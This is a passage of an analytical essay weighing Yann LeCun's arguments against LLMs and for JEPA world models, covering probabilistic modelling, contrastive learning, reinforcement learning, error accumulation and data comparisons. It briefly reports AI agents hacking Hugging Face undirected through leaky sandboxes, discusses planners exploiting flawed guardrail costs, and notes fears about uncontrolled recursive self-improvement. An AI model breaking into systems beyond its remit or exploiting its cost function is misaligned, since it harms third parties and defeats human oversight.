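More general evidence is mixed. Tech Times reports on two preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026, one with a formal proof about JEPA and one with a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle. The following month, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing LeCun's central claim. It connected a JEPA's training error to how far its plans fall short of the best ones, and found that a small representation cannot capture everything that matters, while a large one needs more data.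 In the paper's experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable or the planning was difficult, which is the situation LeCun's argument is about.

Generative models still make objects vanish and shapes drift in long videos, according to *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026). Of the 163 papers in the survey that build world models, only five are about JEPAs. The survey omits much JEPA research because it excludes work on representations that doesn't account for actions, but LeCun's preferred method is still clearly a minority choice. Wang and colleagues find that the approaches are converging, which is consistent with Dreamer 4's mixture of reconstruction and prediction in representation space.

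### Probabilistic models

A machine that plans needs to know which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is. Suppose the left road usually has no delay but occasionally has one of 100 minutes, while the right road always has a delay of 5 minutes. If the chance of a delay on the left road is 1%, its expected delay is 1 minute and the machine should go left. If the chance is 10%, the expected delay is 10 minutes and the machine should go right.

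An energy-based model that gives low energy to both outcomes does not determine which road the machine should take. The machine could plan for the worst case and always go right, or give the two outcomes equal weight, which would put the left road's cost at 50. Neither is sensible when delays are rare. Xing and colleagues make the related criticism that a JEPA without latent variables predicts one next state and treats it as certain.

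LeCun can answer this objection because he regards probabilistic models as a special case of energy-based ones. If z has only two values, normalizing their energies means adding two numbers, which avoids the intractable sum over all possible videos. But the energies then have to match real frequencies, and a training method that only gives plausible futures low energy does not ensure this. In this example at least, the machine needs a probabilistic model of outcomes, though not of pixels, and LeCun tells researchers to give up probabilistic models.

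Video models such as Dreamer 4 avoid the sum in another way, by producing sample futures without calculating the probability of any of them. A machine can draw 1,000 futures and average their costs. If 10 of them contain a delay, it can estimate the risk of delay at about 1%. LeCun's objection to normalization does not apply to this method, although estimating the risk of rare accidents takes many samples.

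Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, puts probabilities into the JEPA itself. In this variational JEPA, the predictor gives a distribution over the next representation instead of a single value. With a Gaussian distribution, the loss for one number s in the representation is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ² + (s − μ)² / 2σ²

where μ is the prediction and σ² its variance. The first term discourages the model from always claiming to be unsure, and the second punishes confident mistakes. The normalizing constant of a Gaussian is known, so LeCun's intractability argument does not apply.

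At the fork, where the car ends up at −1 or +1 with equal probability, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its variance correctly reflects the uncertainty, but its most likely position is at the barrier between the branches. A variational JEPA therefore needs a latent variable or a more flexible distribution to represent a choice like this.

### Contrastive methods

The best argument for contrastive methods comes from *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, a paper LeCun wrote with Garrido, Chen and others. It appeared in June 2022, about six months before he told researchers at NeurIPS to abandon contrastive methods.

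The argument uses LeCun's table with one row per sample and one column per number in the representation. A contrastive penalty can add up the squared products of different rows, so that it is high when different samples look alike. A penalty like VICReg's covariance term adds up the squared products of different columns. Garrido and colleagues relate the two by an identity:

(row penalty) + Σ (row length)⁴ = (column penalty) + Σ (column length)⁴

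If training fixes the lengths of all the rows and all the columns, the penalties differ only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

An example with two samples, each represented by two numbers, shows this. If both representations are (1, 1), the encoder has collapsed, and both penalties are 8. If the representations are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both penalties are 0.

The match is exact only for penalties of this form, and popular contrastive losses such as InfoNCE have a different form, so Garrido and colleagues also ran experiments on images. With careful tuning, the contrastive method SimCLR performed as well as VICReg. They concluded that better tuning and network design could close the gaps others had reported. They also found that non-contrastive methods can work with smaller representations than people had assumed.

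This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's warning that contrastive methods need exponentially many samples. If a column penalty works on an ordinary batch, the corresponding row penalty should work on the same batch, provided the lengths are fixed. The remaining case for his recommendation is mostly practical, since comparing all pairs of rows takes a lot of computation when there are many samples, as does comparing all pairs of columns when representations are large.

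Contrastive training has also produced excellent encoders. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with SigLIP2 and the Perception Encoder, which both learned to match images with their own captions rather than with others. On ImageNet, which tests object recognition, SigLIP2 scored 88.0% and the best V-JEPA 2 model scored 85.1%. On Something-Something v2, which tests movement recognition, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, the Perception Encoder 55.4% and SigLIP2 49.9%.

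Much of that gap probably comes from training on video instead of still images. InternVideo2, a video encoder that relies mainly on contrastive training with text, reached 69.7%. V-JEPA 2 also relies on distillation, so its success only indirectly supports regularized methods.

### Reinforcement learning

Xing and colleagues' main objection to MPC is that the machine has to plan afresh before each action. They say it typically looks no more than 10 or 20 steps ahead, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly and the world model's errors build up. With RL, the machine does most of the computation in advance, practicing inside the world model to learn a policy that can choose an action almost immediately.

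This answers LeCun's complaint that RL takes too many trials, since the trials are imaginary. Dreamer 4 needed no trials in the real game. It did need rewards, which Hafner and colleagues derived from events marked in the recordings, and a fixed list of subtasks to guide it toward the diamond. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed pictures of the intermediate stages to place a cup, so neither system is evidence that a machine can work out a long plan alone.

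An earlier version of Dreamer also supports LeCun's view that a model should learn mostly from prediction and very little from reward. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward signal or the reconstruction signal from shaping the model's representations, and found that the agent depended mainly on reconstruction. However, the prediction in this experiment was generative, which is the kind LeCun rejects.

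Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, again including LeCun, compared planning with RL directly in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025). They tested a planner, PLDM, against several RL methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data. They trained all of them without rewards or trial and error, on 23 datasets of simulated navigation that varied in size, quality and diversity.

With plenty of good data, model-free RL did well. PLDM needed less data, worked better with poor recordings and navigated unfamiliar layouts better. It was about as good as the leading RL methods at combining parts of different recorded routes into a new one. These results are a good reason to follow LeCun's advice for a robot that has only old recordings to learn from. But the tasks are all navigation, and the methods could not act, see what happens and improve, as RL is designed to do.

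David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), defend it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a machine limited to human data cannot discover what people do not already know, so machines have to learn from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL. They want rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

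AlphaProof could make so many attempts because a computer can check each proof reliably and with little compute. LeCun's case against RL is most convincing for machines like cars, which cannot crash 100 million times in order to learn. Silver and Sutton also expect their agents to plan with world models, so they disagree with LeCun less about planning than about what the machine should learn from.

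*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) had already combined the approaches. Like a JEPA, the system predicts future representations and has no decoder, but it also learns from rewards. It uses MPC to search a few steps ahead, starting from actions that a learned policy suggests, and adds a learned estimate of the reward beyond that point. A single agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 simulated control tasks. Apart from its training on rewards, the system closely resembles LeCun's design, including the critic and both modes of acting. "Abandon reinforcement learning" is therefore a misleading summary of what he needs, since RL researchers already know how to train his agent's critic, which estimates outcomes furthest ahead, and its policy, which chooses actions fastest.

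### Specifying the guardrails

Planning makes the cost function more important, because the machine will look for whatever lowers it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a 2023 post on LeCun's position paper that the design has an unsolved technical alignment problem. LeCun leaves the machine's basic motives to the intrinsic cost. Keeping that cost fixed does not help if it is wrong, and Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write one that would reliably make a powerful machine care about people.

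Even a simple guardrail is hard to get right. A car penalized for coming within two meters of a pedestrian might never leave a crowded parking lot. A lower penalty would let it move, but it might also brush past a child to save time. A penalty for predicted injuries seems better, but the car could fail to recognize an injury.

Search makes such mistakes more dangerous. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner examines up to 9,000 action sequences for one plan. If a car's planner did the same, and its model failed to predict the collision in one of every 1,000 harmful sequences, several harmful plans could look safe. They might also look fastest, because the car would not slow down to avoid people, and the planner would then choose one.

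LeCun has compared guardrails to laws, which also penalize bad behavior. People write laws imperfectly and revise them, and engineers could do the same with guardrails after a failure. That is a reasonable plan for a household robot, whose failures are likely to be small and visible. It is less reassuring for the human-level machines LeCun wants to build, because a machine that plans well could do serious damage before anyone corrects its cost function.

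## Whether language models can lead to human-level AI

LLMs go against all four of LeCun's recommendations. They are generative and probabilistic, since they assign a probability to every candidate for the next token. They are first trained by maximum likelihood, which LeCun counts as a contrastive method. Developers then train the strongest models further with RL, rewarding answers that people rate highly or, for programs and proofs, answers that pass an automatic check.

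But LeCun's main technical objections to such models concern video, and he accepts that generative prediction works for text. He therefore argues against LLMs on other grounds, saying that their errors accumulate, that text gives them too little data, and that being skilled with text does not mean understanding the physical world.

### What LeCun means by human-level AI

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in people and animals, which need not reach the human level. Human-level AI would have all of a person's capabilities and might be better than people in some areas. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, so he disputes only the route and the timing.

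LeCun thinks that most people who say "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean human-level AI, and that the word "general" is a mistake. If human intelligence were general, he says, a $30 gadget could not beat its owner at chess. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He may be right about the word, but this has little bearing on whether LLMs can lead to human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything people can do would be human-level whether or not anyone called it general.

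According to 雷峰网, LeCun proposed in his September keynote to measure a system's intelligence by how quickly it learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that quickly, not by its knowledge or practiced skills. By this standard, a child who clears the table for the first time may show more intelligence than a machine that proves a theorem after practicing on millions of other theorems.

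The test is reasonable, but LeCun's example of the teenager learning to drive has to be interpreted carefully, because the teenager has already spent 17 years watching things move. A fair comparison would also start after the LLM's training and measure how quickly it learns a new task from instructions or a few examples.

### Whether errors accumulate

In his 2024 lecture, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

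P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that LLMs were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In 2025 he kept the conclusion but added the condition "assuming independence of errors" to the formula.

The condition makes a large difference. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of the questions it receives and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per token, so the formula predicts that almost none of its 1,000-token answers will be correct, but half of them are.

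The formula also assumes that a mistake is permanent. A model that writes out its reasoning can go wrong, notice, and go back. Let c be the probability, at each token, that a model on the wrong track returns to the right one. In the long run, the probability P of being on the right track settles at the level where departures and returns balance:

P × e = (1 − P) × c, so P = c / (c + e)

If e is 0.01 and c is 0.1, P is 91% and stays there however long the answer gets. Lowering c to 0.0001 reduces P to 1%. If c is zero, the model never recovers and LeCun's formula applies. The argument therefore depends on how often models catch their mistakes, which cannot be determined from a formula.

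Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is a problem for LeCun's version. He complained in 2024 that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation per token, and in the keynote he described chain of thought as a way of making up for this. But by his formula, with e at 0.01, a 10-token answer would be right 90% of the time, and adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cut this to about 0.004%. Developers use long chains of thought because they improve the answers, so either the models correct many of their errors or most errors in the reasoning do not spoil the answer.

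An outside checker helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is less than one in 10³⁰. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model retries that step, the model needs about 200 attempts at individual steps to finish the proof.

The longest example comes from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even if each line were a single token, a model that could not correct itself would need an error rate below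 one in 25 million tokens to have an even chance of getting every line right. It is much more likely that the models made many mistakes and fixed the ones that Lean rejected.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this is the theorem the author intended. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, including 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a Xena Project post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Most other work has no check as strict as Lean. A model that writes a business plan has to rely largely on its own judgment to find its mistakes, and LeCun's argument still partly applies there.

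LeCun has an answer to the argument about the checker. He told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that a system that generates many candidates and selects the best one is no longer a pure LLM. He considers this a very primitive kind of search, and wants machines to search among abstract representations instead of strings of tokens. This is a fair description of what has changed, but it means that the formula does not apply to the systems people now use for difficult problems. Those systems did not need the redesign he had in mind, and an LLM still produces their candidates one token at a time.

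### Whether a child sees more data

LeCun's second argument compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child sees in the first four years of life. His estimates changed considerably between the two lectures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Data for the LLM, in bytes** | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
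| Optic nerve fibers | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fiber | 10 | 1 |
| **Data for the child, in bytes** | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data relative to the LLM's | about 50 times | about 1.2 times |

Most of the child's lead disappeared because LeCun cut his estimate of the data each nerve fiber carries to a tenth. He also tripled the number of tokens and raised the bytes per token by half, making the text 4.5 times larger. Training sets did grow in this period, but the tenfold cut was only a change in his estimate, which shows how uncertain the comparison is.

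Dina reports that LeCun was still arguing in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In the September keynote, he estimated that the child's visual data and the chatbot's text each amount to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and concluded that text alone contains far too little information for human-level intelligence.

Equal totals don't support that conclusion. If a child and an LLM receive the same number of bytes, the number of bytes cannot explain why the child understands the world better. On the 2025 figures, adding 30% to the training text would give the LLM more bytes than the child, and LeCun would surely not accept that the LLM then understood the world better.

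Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for a minute receives 120 million bytes, as much as 40 million tokens of text, or a few hundred novels. A child born blind receives almost none of the data in his estimate but can still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. Such a child does have touch, hearing and the ability to move around, so the example is compatible with LeCun's view that text is not enough, and only counts against measuring the difference in bytes from the optic nerve.

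A shortage of video would be easy to fix. LeCun notes on both slides that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. He also said in the keynote that there are billions of hours of driving recordings, including the drivers' actions, and that nobody has used them to build a car that can drive anywhere. This supports a different claim, that current methods learn too little from each hour of video. The study he posted with Balestriero in October, which Cadot describes, is more relevant to that claim because it compares what models have learned as well as how much data they received.

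### Mathematics and tools

In a 2024 lecture, LeCun listed several things LLMs were not good for, including "Reasoning, planning, math" and using tools such as search engines and calculators. He was describing the models of the time, but the list was also part of a case against the whole approach, because he also said that LLMs "can not approach human-level intelligence".

The mathematics entry in LeCun's 2024 list is now badly out of date, because the model behind the Riemann proof was Claude, an LLM. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the proof but that it began to leave him "in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). His guiding role also fits LeCun's prediction to Manyika that scientists would work with AI for a long time as a PhD advisor works with a student. But when LeCun wrote the list, he didn't expect the student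 to be an LLM that is good at mathematics.

OpenAI's October release is harder to use as evidence about LLMs because the company did not disclose the design of the system, which it called "an internal frontier model". According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the release contained 372 papers, including one with a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized LLMs, objected that without knowing the design, nobody could judge whether the method would work outside mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he allows that the system could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

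LeCun has changed his position on mathematics. At a panel in Seoul on October 12, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, whereas in both lectures he had said that LLMs could not be controlled or made non-toxic.

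In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. He may be right about who was to blame, but his explanation depends on the agents having abilities that he said LLMs lacked in 2024, because breaking into another company's systems takes several steps and a good command of software tools.

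### Cars and robots

Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by announcing on X that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that he had just learned this, yet there were still no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, and robots came nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training. The Telugu news site Andhrajyothy (2026) reported the exchange. In *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) quotes LeCun as calling an AI that cannot drive a funny sort of superintelligence.

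This argument is better than the formula or the byte count. Musk once expected Tesla to reach Level 5 in 2021, but its new Cybercab is only at Level 4, which limits it to certain areas and conditions. LeCun explains the contrast with mathematics by Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. If he is right, even a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that a machine could soon clear a table.

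However, Level 5 is a strict standard, and a Level 4 car drives without a person at the wheel. LeCun said in the keynote that the cars closest to Level 4 rely on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit world models, rather than on imitating huge numbers of human drivers. That supports his view that a machine needs a world model to act, but engineers designed these models, and he wants machines to learn them by watching.

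Results in robotics do not favor LeCun's methods over the ones he rejects either. Cosmos Policy, which uses a generative video model, still failed many trials on one of its two sets of simulated tasks, and V-JEPA 2, which is built on LeCun's principles, needed people to supply pictures of a task's intermediate stages. Neither is close to a robot that can tidy a stranger's kitchen. If the lack of such a robot counts against generative models, it also counts against JEPAs, although researchers have put far less money and time into JEPAs.

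Part of the delay may come from hardware rather than a lack of intelligence. Musk has admitted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, still has problems with safety, design and durability that will slow its production. LeCun thinks the hardware is already good enough to show that robots lack intelligence. He said in the keynote that engineers can build a robot with a cat's physical abilities but cannot make it clever enough to bounce off a wall and the furniture to reach the top of a cupboard by itself, as a cat can.

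### Whether an LLM could help build its successor

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. According to Giella, Wang warned on X that superintelligence would arrive soon and that people's response over the next year would have great consequences. He opposes a "handover" of society to AI, and he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

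Recursive self-improvement offers a way around LeCun's objections. An LLM would only have to help researchers invent a machine that could drive a car or understand a kitchen, not do these things itself. Mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun exempted in Seoul, make up a large part of AI research. An LLM could work on the open problems on his list, such as hierarchical planning or JEPAs with latent variables.

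LeCun expects progress to be slower than this. He told Manyika that human-like intelligence still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scaling up the current approach will not provide them. In Seoul he said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman machine cannot appear suddenly.

The Riemann proof makes the first of these replies less convincing, since a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years presumably needed new ideas too. But Lean can quickly reject a bad step in a proof. Testing a new kind of world model requires training it and often running it on a robot, which takes much longer and gives a less definite answer. How far LLMs can speed up that work matters more to LeCun's forecast than whether they can drive. His advice not to work on LLMs assumes that they will contribute little to discovering whatever replaces them.
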